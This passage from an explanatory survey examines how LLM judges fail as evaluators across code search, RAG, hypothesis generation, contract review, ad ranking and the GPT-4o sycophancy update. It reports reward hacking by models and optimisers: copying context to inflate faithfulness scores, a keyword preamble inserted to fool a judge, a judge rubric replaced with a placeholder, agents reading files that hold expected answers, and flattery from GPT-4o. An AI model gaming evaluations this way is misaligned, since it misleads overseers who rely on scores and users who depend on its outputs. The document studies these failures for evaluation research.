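These results do not show that Sonnet was trying to fool the judge. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies cheating on programming tests, cautions that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. An honest mistake that the judge also makes produces the same pattern and harms the code's users just as much.

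On a second task, parsing written durations, 37 candidates diverged in one run and 41 in the other, but both runs ended with fully correct code. The other two tasks showed no effect because Sonnet solved them correctly from the first round, so the search had no overrated candidates to keep. These results show that an ordinary loop with a packaged judge can fail this way, but with only two affected tasks, one generator and one family of judges, they provide little evidence of how often it happens. Gozel founded a company that assesses automated evaluators and so has a commercial interest in the result, though the stored candidates and tests are public and anyone can rerun them.

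### Checking the hidden tests

Faulty hidden tests could miss bad code or fail correct code. To look for misses, Gozel wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs, and the hidden tests caught fifteen. The sixteenth sorts the user's list as a side effect. The test meant to catch this used a list that was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing.

To look for invented failures, Gozel tried to trace every hidden test to a sentence in the task description. Two tests had no such sentence, which Gozel noticed only after the runs had finished. One required the interval program to leave its input unchanged, and the other required the duration program to raise an error for certain kinds of input. Gozel then replayed all 1,642 stored candidates against each test separately. Leaving out the two unjustified tests did not change the number of diverged candidates in any run.

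The interval task had only three hidden tests, and every program passed the one that checked that the input was unchanged. That test raised the average without distinguishing between programs. Without it, average correctness over the first run falls from 0.68 to 0.52. A correctness of 0.667 on this task means that a program passed two of the three tests, not that it works on two thirds of inputs. The count of diverged candidates is more reliable than the correctness figures.

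Gozel proposes that a hidden test adds information only if some wrong program fails it while passing all the visible tests. Twelve of the thirteen hidden tests met this condition.

### Committing to an answer first

Gozel also tried a defence from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). In Zhou's self-play setup, a model answers school mathematics problems, judges its own answers without an answer key, and trains to prefer the answers it accepted over the ones it rejected. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow.

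The earlier formula for a judge's pass rate $p$ at true accuracy $\theta$ also limits the size of this gap. With $f = 1 - q_0$ for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts,

$$p - \theta \;\le\; (1-\theta)f \;\le\; 1-\theta$$

If a model is right 20% of the time, the gap can be as large as 0.8. When Zhou let the same model reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time on a related set of problems, and the gap after self-play was 0.09.

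Zhou told a judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then tested commit-first judging, in which the judge must write down its own answer in a fixed format before making any comparison, and the candidate's answer is accepted only if the two match. This cut false acceptance to 1.2%. Both tests used the same judge model on 128 problems, with the candidate's answer in the prompt, and the number of wrong answers accepted fell from roughly 65 to one. Zhou concludes that a judge reading a plausible answer tends to drift towards it while "checking", and that committing to its own answer first prevents this.

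If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake itself. So

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. The judge model solved 93% of these problems, which gives a ceiling of 7%. A false acceptance rate of 71.9% is ten times that, so the judge with step-by-step instructions cannot have been solving the problems independently.

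Zhou also trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better judge prevented a false gain, but the model's accuracy still hardly changed.

Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight evaluation frameworks and found 24 for tasks where it makes sense for the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the candidate. None of them required this. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the candidate already in view, the method that failed in Zhou's test. All nine derive from a single prompt, which Gozel traced through a typing error repeated in the copies.

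### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In Gozel's commit-first runs, the judge wrote one solution to each task before the search began and compared every candidate with it. On the interval task, the number of diverged candidates fell from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs, and the final code was fully correct.

On the duration task, the defence increased the number of diverged candidates from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so candidates with the same fault matched it. One run recovered to a correctness of 0.958. The other ended at 0.667, exactly the score of the judge's own solution, while the combined score was 0.99. Having the judge commit to its solution first stops a candidate from persuading it, but any mistake in that solution becomes part of the standard for every candidate. Because this judge error is systematic, fresh candidates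 would not reveal it.

Zhou found a similar limit with more problems and smaller models. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge chose among them. When the same model was the judge, choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one raised the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Having the judge commit to its own solution first widened the gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

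The ceiling of $1-s$ also relies on an exact match, which is easy to check for numbers but not for programs or summaries. Two correct programs can look quite different, and two good summaries can share hardly a sentence. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports related experiments in which the judge received a reference answer instead of writing one. On 500 pairs, a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy (its average success rate on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. On summaries, where many different outputs are acceptable, a reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors. This effect was small, and whether it was statistically significant depended on the scoring method. Still, a judge that compares outputs with one particular summary may well penalise good ones that differ from it.

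### Testing whether the judge can do the task

A developer can test the judge's ability before relying on it. Gozel asked each judge model to solve each task three times and ran the hidden tests on the answers. The twelve calls per model cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus. Haiku solved the interval task all three times. Opus solved it once, and its answers contained variants of the mistake it had praised in the candidates. Neither model solved the duration task.

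These results are consistent with the packaged judge's behaviour, since Haiku resisted the faulty interval code and Opus did not. They also show that the larger model is not always the better judge for a given task. They are harder to reconcile with the commit-first results. If Opus solves the interval task only a third of the time, its committed solution should usually have been wrong, yet the defence worked in both runs. Gozel recorded the committed solution in only one of them, and it was correct. At that rate, the chance of two correct solutions in a row is one in nine. Three attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%), so the perfect result on the interval task may be partly due to luck. When the judge commits to a single solution per task, running that solution against hidden tests is a better check than estimating how often the judge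 succeeds.

Larger studies with human labels support the basic idea. *No Free Labels* (2025) collected human verdicts on 1,200 model responses, with many of the questions from business and finance. Judges agreed with people much less often on questions they could not answer themselves. A reference answer written by the judge helped only on questions it could already answer, while one written by a person helped overall. An average over all questions can hide this when the judge can answer most of them. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in three languages that judges without a reference answer give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotators.

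### A judge in place of an exact checker

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines when a judge can replace an exact checker in an acceptance rule. The optimiser they used edits an agent's written instructions and normally accepts a new version only if the agent then gets more answers right according to an answer key.

Their model assumes that a judge without a key has to solve the question in order to grade it. Suppose there are $k$ possible answers and the judge's own answer is right with probability $c$. The judge passes a candidate that matches its answer. It then passes a correct candidate with probability $c$. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, it passes a wrong candidate with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

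$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

The formula gives an AUC above 0.5, the level of a coin toss, only if $c > 1/k$, which means the judge must be right more often than random guessing. With four options and a judge that is right 63% of the time, the AUC is 0.75.

Mistakes are often spread unevenly. If the judge makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate with probability $\rho$, the AUC becomes $\tfrac12(1 + c - \rho)$, which is below 0.5 whenever $\rho > c$. Gozel's interval task looks like such a case, because Opus and Sonnet shared a misconception. Beating chance is therefore necessary for a useful judge but not sufficient.

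The value of $c$ is easy to overestimate. Claude Sonnet scored 84% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished. Counting unfinished questions as failures lowered the score to 63%, and the model scored 55% on a similar but less widely circulated set.

Chen and colleagues first recorded judges' scores during normal runs without using them in any decision. They then let the judges control acceptance, and compared this with using the exact checker and with accepting at random. A judge "passed" the preliminary test if its AUC on answers to the same question was clearly above 0.5.

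| Task | What decides acceptance | Final score | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Exact checker | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| | Judge that passed | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| | Judge that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| | Chance | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Research mathematics | Exact checker | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| | Judge that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| | Chance | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

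The judge that passed the preliminary test never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected so many good ones that its final score was no better than random acceptance. On mathematics, the judge that failed did worse than random acceptance in both runs. The scores are averages over two or three runs, and on factual questions the ranges for the passing judge and random acceptance overlap. The test may help a developer avoid judges that accept harmful changes. There is no evidence yet that a judge that passes it will improve the system or remain reliable over a long search.

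### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question because pooling answers to different questions can overstate how well a judge chooses between candidates. Sonnet's AUC as a judge was 0.855 when they pooled answers to different factual questions, but 0.735 within single questions. A judge that only recognises easy questions, and gives high scores to every answer to them, will look good in the pooled figure but be useless for best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

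Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the resulting loss. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), each with four responses that had stored reference scores. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would consider usable.

Each score is the sum of an average for the prompt and a deviation for the particular response:

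$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Best-of-N depends only on the deviations, since $\mu_x$ is the same for every candidate. The correlation between the judge's deviations and the reference deviations was only 0.27. Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible gain the judge delivered:

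$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

The answer was 21%.

Ties account for part of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. The selection is then random, and the selected response has an average quality of 0.74, even if the score correctly reflects that the prompt is easy.

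Asking the judge to compare two responses directly produces fewer ties, and on 7,000 pairs it raised recovery from 21% to 61% of the possible gain. But when Landesberg had judges compare all four responses to a prompt with one another, they did worse than when they scored each response separately. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40. The choice of judge also made a large difference. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 19%.

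The choice of test data can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good responses apart. Rescaling the scores to match the reference more closely also raised the overall correlation, but it left the choices almost unchanged because rescaling preserves the order of the scores. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain from four candidates. The reference scores are imperfect measures of quality, and the study covers a single round of selection, whereas a loop like Gozel's selects again in every round from candidates that descend from the judge's earlier selections.

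## Retrieved answers, research hypotheses and a self-improving agent: judge scores compared with the truth

Most text can't be tested the way code can, but some tasks come with known answers, such as an answer key for medical questions, a table that already holds the result of every experiment, or human reviewers' rulings on contract clauses. Developers can keep those answers out of the search and use them as a held-out judge, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor.

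### Medical answers copied from the source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds (the context) to the prompt of a language model, which then writes the answer. Developers rarely have a correct answer for every question, so they often use reference-free judges, which score the model's answer using only the question and the context.

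RAGAS, an open-source package for evaluating such systems, has a Faithfulness score of this kind. As *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes it, a judge model splits the answer into separate claims and decides whether the context supports each one:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The context supports any sentence copied from it, so a copied answer can get full marks without answering the question.

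In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained RAG models with the reinforcement-learning methods GRPO and GDPO. The reward came from easily computed word-overlap measures that stood in for the judges' criteria. The models learnt to copy the context word for word.

Models trained with the pipeline's own trainer had an average accuracy of 0.21 on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, against 0.51 for the base model. Nagori counted only answers that a model stated itself. Random guessing among three options would give about 0.33, so many of the trained models' outputs probably contained no answer. That fits Nagori's finding that accuracy fell where copied text replaced the answer. Where a model answered before copying, its output still contained the answer, and the copied text only added clutter.

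Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (r = −0.74). With so few models, the strength of the relationship is uncertain (the 95% interval is roughly −0.92 to −0.29). Copying appeared in three model families, on a general-domain benchmark, and under every reward weighting Nagori tried that gave credit for overlap with the context.

Some ways of gaming the judge do less harm. RAGAS measures relevance by having the judge model write three questions that the answer would fit and comparing them with the original question, so repeating the question in the answer can raise the score. When Nagori's models repeated the question in tagged text, their accuracy did not fall.

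Heavy copying also left many answers without a score. RAGAS Faithfulness returned nothing for 28 to 41% of answers from the models that copied most, compared with 4 to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. If a judge scores a share $c$ of the answers and their average is $m$, the average over all answers could be anywhere between

$$cm \quad \text{and} \quad cm + (1-c)$$

In an invented example, a trained model averages 0.95 with 65% of its answers scored, and the base model averages 0.88 with 95% scored. If each unscored answer could score anywhere from 0 to 1, the average over all answers is between 0.62 and 0.97 for the trained model and between 0.84 and 0.89 for the base model. The trained model has the higher reported average but could be much worse overall.

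Missing scores do not prove that a model has gamed the judge. *IndoNutriQA* (2026) reports 32 unscorable outputs from a nutrition question-answering system that nobody had tuned to a judge. In Nagori's experiment, nearly all of the base model's answers to the same questions were scorable, which is evidence that the training caused the missing scores.

Developers often add penalties to block shortcuts. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), the reward drops by 0.5 when the answer tag is missing and by 0.3 when the answer is shorter than 50 characters. A long copied passage inside the right tags incurs neither penalty. Nagori trained models with and without a format penalty, and with and without a cleaning step, on six matched random seeds. The penalty made copying worse, with a copy rate of 0.99 compared with 0.27 for cleaning alone.

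Penalising the copying can lead a model to write empty sentences instead. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a reward that gives credit for sentences the model wrote itself, with one test for copied sentences and another for empty ones. On one set of questions, removing the copy test raised the copied share from 28.6% to 46.3%. Removing only the test for empty sentences raised the empty share from 10.9% to 17.2%. Both shares also rose on the other four sets.

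### Hypotheses tuned to ratings of novelty and quality

Word overlap is a crude measure of answer quality. A judge that follows its instructions well can also do damage if those instructions specify the wrong criteria. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) studies systems that write research hypotheses. Developers usually select such systems by a judge's ratings of novelty and quality, because nobody yet knows whether a new hypothesis is true. Yang and Shi instead used two benchmarks for which other researchers had already run every possible experiment and stored the results.

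The first, NAS-Bench-201, covers small neural networks with six connections and five possible operations on each. It gives every network's accuracy on three image datasets. A hypothesis names an edit and a condition, and states whether the edit helps more or less when the condition holds. Its truth depends on

$$\Delta = (\text{average effect where the condition holds}) - (\text{average effect where it does not})$$

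The hypothesis is true if $\Delta$ has the stated sign and is at least 2 percentage points in size on each of the three datasets. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true. The models often proposed that a 3×3 convolution on a certain connection helps less when an earlier connection is absent. This hypothesis has the right sign on every dataset but misses the threshold on one by 0.07 points, so it counts as false. The second benchmark, HPOBench, covers the training settings of a simple network and has 41 true hypotheses out of 296.

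Claude Opus 5.5 acted as both optimiser and judge. As optimiser, it proposed three new versions of the system in each of three rounds, and could change the system's instructions, how it was divided into roles and how it selected hypotheses. As judge, it gave ratings from 1 to 10 for novelty and for quality, and the sum of the two was the score to beat. During this search, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the hypotheses, all about NAS-Bench-201. Yang and Shi then compared the resulting system with a plain request for ten hypotheses, in 24 fresh runs each. They used three models as writers and registered their predictions in advance.

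| Benchmark | Writer | Judge's total, plain → tuned | Precision, plain → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | not rated at first | 0.79 → 0.43 |
| | Opus | 8.25 → 8.88 | 0.87 → 0.28 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.04 → 8.63 | 0.69 → 0.26 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 8.12 → 9.17 | 0.82 → 0.43 |
| | Opus | 8.17 → 9.96 | 0.90 → 0.42 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 → 8.63 | 0.89 → 0.35 |

Precision, the share of a run's hypotheses that are true, fell by 46 to 68%, while the judge's ratings rose in every pair it rated. A later round of judging included Sonnet's runs on NAS-Bench-201, where the tuned system also scored higher, by 0.67.

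In 72 runs before the optimisation, the judge's quality rating rose with the number of true hypotheses (correlation 0.53). Its novelty rating was higher for hypotheses that other models gave a lower probability (correlation −0.58). Unlikely hypotheses are more often false, so the two halves of the score conflicted, and the optimiser could raise the score more through novelty.

The winning instructions banned two types of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", but these were the types most often true. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of hypotheses are true when the condition concerns the connection being edited, 17.3% when the condition removes another connection, and 6.7% in all other cases. Hypotheses in this last group rose from 3% of Sonnet's output to 74%.

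On HPOBench, the ban explains only part of the loss of precision. The change in hypothesis types alone would have left precision between 0.80 and 0.96, but Yang and Shi measured 0.35 to 0.43. The hypotheses were therefore also worse than others of the same type. On NAS-Bench-201, they could not separate the two explanations because a plain request produced almost no hypotheses of the remaining type.

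To test whether the judge was responding to style, Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation attached to each hypothesis and had all 288 runs judged again. Opus still preferred the tuned system in four of the six pairs, always because of novelty. With the explanations restored, it preferred the tuned system in all six. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the tuned system higher for novelty and lower for quality in every pair, so that system's total rose by at most 0.33. Persuasive explanations therefore account for some of the gain, mainly on HPOBench, but both judges also found the hypotheses themselves more novel. Two judgings of the same run barely agreed, and only averages over many runs were repeatable.

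Yang and Shi also used a score that gives credit for surprise only when a hypothesis is true:

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h)$$

Here $T_h$ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and $\pi_h$ is the probability that a panel of other models gave it, adjusted to match the tables. Ten hypotheses with a probability of 0.8 each, eight of them true, give a score of 0. Ten with a probability of 0.3 each, four of them true, give a score of 1, although only half as many are true. The judge-tuned system also made this trade, although it was not tuned to do so, and gained about one point in two of the six pairs. Yang and Shi therefore accept a gain in $R$ only if precision stays at or above 80% of the baseline's, a rule similar to a non-inferiority check.

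These results come from a single tuned system, produced by one run of the optimiser, and the same model served as optimiser and judge. They show that tuning to a judge can greatly reduce precision, but not how often it does. When Yang and Shi replaced the judge's ratings with a score computed partly from the tables, one of two optimiser runs produced a system with a precision of 0.83, slightly above the 0.79 from the plain request.

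### A contract-review agent and the judge's keywords

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote agents' prompts over several months of production use, mostly in contract review. One model diagnosed an agent's failures, a second drafted a change to its prompt, and a third reviewed the draft. In the compliance tasks, human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules, which words showed it, and why. A program compared the agent's decision and quoted words with the reviewer's, and a judge model decided whether the two explanations meant the same thing.

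This judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser found the weakness without any hint and changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi says the agent's precision in finding defects did not change, but gives no figure for it.

The size of the rise is also hard to interpret. Wahi does not state the number of cases. Among sample sizes up to 100, only 65 could produce both percentages, but none of the listed task sets has 65 cases, so the two figures may come from different samples. The 23.1% was probably too low as well. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both rejected a clause about revenue targets, for different but compatible reasons, and the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. The preamble would turn such wrongly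 failed answers into passes along with the bad ones, so neither percentage is a good measure of how well the agent reasoned.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. After tuning, it matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of the small subset used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. Wahi gives the size of the subset as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another, so agreement on the remaining directories was only about 41 to 45%.

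Overfitting is the obvious explanation, though a difference in labelling may have contributed. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39. If the subset was the 15 that people rated, both the directories and the source of the labels changed, and the fall reflects the two together.

On the full set, four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the 46.3% at the start. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the same rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi treats this as the one change that worked, but the gain is from 25 matching directories to 28, which could easily be luck in a sample this size.

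Other failures occurred without any mistake by the judge. In an early version of Wahi's code-quality loop, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, and the software silently filled in a 3 for each missing score. Since the reference ratings were mostly near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt. Only a human audit found the fault. RAGAS drops missing scores, which also made the average look better than it should have.

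Some agents could also read files, and they found earlier results that contained the expected answers. On one contract task, an agent with file access passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without it. One case exposed the copying because its expected answer wrongly called an ordinary full stop a fatal violation, an answer no agent would reach by honest analysis. Wahi now plants impossible cases, called canaries, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

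Wahi's main remedy is a set of mechanical checks that no model's approval can override. They limit the number of edits and examples in a change, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still has the required format. The loop then reruns the task and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. In about fifty iterations, these safeguards stopped 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of them, but they made the results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

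A short preamble of keywords raises the pass rate and would pass all these mechanical checks. The safeguards catch only faults that a program can recognise, so they miss explanations that sound better without being better. The evidence also comes from single runs on one family of models, mostly with fewer than 20 cases per task, and on private systems that outsiders cannot rerun.

### What fresh items would have shown

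In the main failure of each study, a new sample scored by the same judge would have repeated the false gain.

| System | What raised the score | What exposed it | Fresh items, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Copied text, with unscored answers left out | PubMedQA's answer key | Would miss the lost accuracy, but a count of missing scores would give a warning |
| Hypotheses | A novelty criterion that favours unlikely claims | Complete tables of results | Missed it in fresh runs and on a second benchmark |
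| Contract review | The judge's preferred keywords | Precision in finding defects | Would almost certainly miss it |

For medical answers, Nagori repeated the test on papers published after each model's training data ended, and the copying attack worked every time. The RAGAS judge was formally held out, since training never optimised against it, but it favours copied text for the same reason as the word-overlap reward. Replacing the reward with this judge would therefore not have helped.

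Wahi recommends a fixed held-out set against both the keyword preamble and the overfitted code judge. It helps only with the second problem, where agreement dropped as soon as the judge was applied to other directories. Wahi's best evidence of real improvement has the same limitation. On 100 contract cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. The similar gains make memorisation unlikely, but because a language model graded both groups, they cannot show that the contract edits improved.

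Yang and Shi's own measurements had a similar problem. Their first score for surprise used other models' estimates of how likely an edit was to have a higher effect under the condition. It counted all the remaining probability as the chance of a lower effect, although much of it belonged to "no difference". As a result, no true hypothesis about a lower effect could count as surprising, and more than half of the true hypotheses were of that type. With the faulty score, Claude models appeared to benefit from seeing experimental results, and this finding passed three pre-registered stages of testing. After an outside audit found the flaw and the score was corrected, the benefit did not appear in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was inconclusive.

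*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect directly. The researchers trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, and a program calculated the true quality of each explanation exactly. One proxy reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, a test that is easier to pass by citing too many. One late explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. On 96 held-out items, the average proxy score was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against a language-model judge instead raised true quality to 0.865.

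## Second judges and live users: advertising text and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An advertising email has no correct answer to check against, so the only direct way to learn which wording people respond to is to send it, and every live test uses up recipients. A second reward model, trained on different data, can serve as a held-out judge without using up recipients. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used both live tests and a second reward model at Meta in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*.

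### Two rankers trained on different experiments

Meta had records of past A/B tests, in which advertisers showed different texts to randomly chosen groups of people. Response rates vary between campaigns for reasons unrelated to wording, so the researchers used only how the texts ranked within each test. They used these rankings to train a ranker, a Bradley–Terry reward model that predicts which of two texts will get more responses.

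The ranker then guides a language model whose weights stay fixed. The language model writes five alternatives to an existing text, which the ranker puts in order. The language model uses this ranking to write a critique of what seems to work, then writes five more alternatives. A developer can run any number of these refinement rounds.

To find out how many rounds of refinement help, the researchers split the past experiments into two sets, with no advertiser's account in both, and trained a ranker on each set. One ranker guided the writing and the other only scored the results. The table gives the average gain over the texts written before the first round.

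| | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker that guided the writing | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| Held-out ranker | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

The two rankers may use different scales, so comparisons are safest within a row. In the second round, the guiding ranker's score rose slightly while the held-out ranker's score lost more than a third of its gain. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.355 means a 59% chance of beating an unrefined text, and a lead of 0.160 means 54%. The researchers chose one round, but a developer with only the guiding ranker would have chosen two.

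Overfitting to the guiding ranker explains the second round well, but it does not fully explain the third, where that ranker's score also fell. Perhaps the language model was running out of useful edits.

The held-out ranker can expose mistakes that the guiding ranker learnt from its own set of experiments, including mistakes it would repeat on any number of new texts, but not mistakes that both rankers learnt. For example, if misleading subject lines get more responses for most advertisers, both rankers will favour them.

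Another option is a held-out judge that is stronger than the one used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that is used only for evaluation and scores responses by unanimous verdict. The paper treats the panel as a better reference, not as the truth. Each model's agreement with medical and science graders was about 80 out of 100 (macro-F1), roughly the level at which such graders agree with one another.

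### Fifty emails and five million recipients

For the main live test, Lee, Samson and colleagues used a smaller ranker trained on one advertiser's own experiments. After a human review, 40 refined texts and 10 written by people competed in a promotional email to 5.1 million recipients. The measure of success was the share of recipients who opened the email.

The researchers sent the emails in three batches. In the first, each text went to an equal share of recipients. For the later batches they used Thompson sampling, which uses the results so far to calculate each text's probability of being the best, then sends the text to that share of the next batch. A text with a 20% chance of being the best goes to 20% of the next recipients, and a text that is clearly worse goes to almost none.

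The six most successful texts were all refined, and the best had an open rate 45.1% higher than that of the best human text. In two smaller tests, the lead was 46.7% for a push notification and 36.2% for another email.

The ranker did not identify the winning text, which it placed 19th of 50. Its top-ranked text finished 43rd, below the average human text. Six texts beat the best human text; none of them were in the ranker's top ten, but five were in its top 30. This is weak support for the researchers' view that the ranker is good at building a shortlist, because 30 texts drawn at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The ranker had already helped to choose the 40 refined texts, so it may have had little basis left for distinguishing between them.

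The live test also gives little evidence of how much the ranker contributed to the texts. It included no texts that the language model had written without the ranker's guidance, and the best of 40 texts has an advantage over the best of 10. At least half of the refined texts did no better than the average human one. The refined set had a few very good texts and many poor ones, and only the recipients' behaviour could distinguish the good from the poor.

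In simulations based on the measured open rates, adaptive allocation by Thompson sampling lost fewer opens than equal allocation. With 100,000 recipients and the ranker's top 30 texts in the test, both methods found a text better than the best human one in every run. Compared with sending everyone the best text, the average loss per recipient was 0.44 times the average human text's open rate under equal allocation and 0.16 times under Thompson sampling. With only the ranker's top ten in the test, neither method could succeed, because the texts that beat the human ones were not included.

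Testing an email on recipients reliably shows whether they open it, but not whether they then buy anything or feel misled. The study does not report purchases.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Live tests are also scarce for teams that develop chat assistants. At Meta, each test takes seven days to measure user engagement. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, audited a predictor that helps decide which candidate assistants get a test. A classifier reads a candidate's responses to 4,832 fixed conversations and estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula fitted to past experiments then combines this score with three other features to predict the effect on engagement.

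The researchers froze the formula and compared its predictions with later experiments. The main comparison covers 113 pairs of versions from eight experiments. Live results showed a clear effect in 68 pairs. The formula predicted a direction for 75 pairs and was right for 58, which gives an F1 score (twice the number of correct predictions, divided by the sum of predictions and clear effects) of 81.1%. It never predicted the opposite of a clear result. The classifier's score alone reached an F1 of 34.3% and pointed the wrong way 31 times.

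All 31 of those errors came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers. One feature in the formula records which model is in the higher tier, and an analysis of an earlier batch found that this feature corrected the direction. The formula therefore corrected for a known bias of the classifier, but the classifier itself remained just as bad at comparing responses from such models. Among the 78 pairs in the same tier, F1 was 66.7% with the formula and 63.0% without it, too small a difference to establish an improvement. Most everyday uses of the predictor are in this group, because teams use it to compare system prompts and training checkpoints of one model.

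Li and colleagues made every prediction before the experiment but chose the analysis after seeing the results. They had data only on completed experiments, so they could not count the good candidates that such a filter would discard. They use the predictor to set priorities and leave launch decisions to live experiments and human review. They warn that "Engagement is not user welfare." A user may return within six hours because an answer was useful or because it was not.

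### The GPT-4o update

Live users can approve of a version that serves them badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

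OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can change what training favours. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the feedback signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the feedback signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply leads by

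$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

The flattering reply scores higher overall once $w$ exceeds one third, although the main signal still scores the candid one higher. OpenAI's two accounts of the update do not give the real weights.

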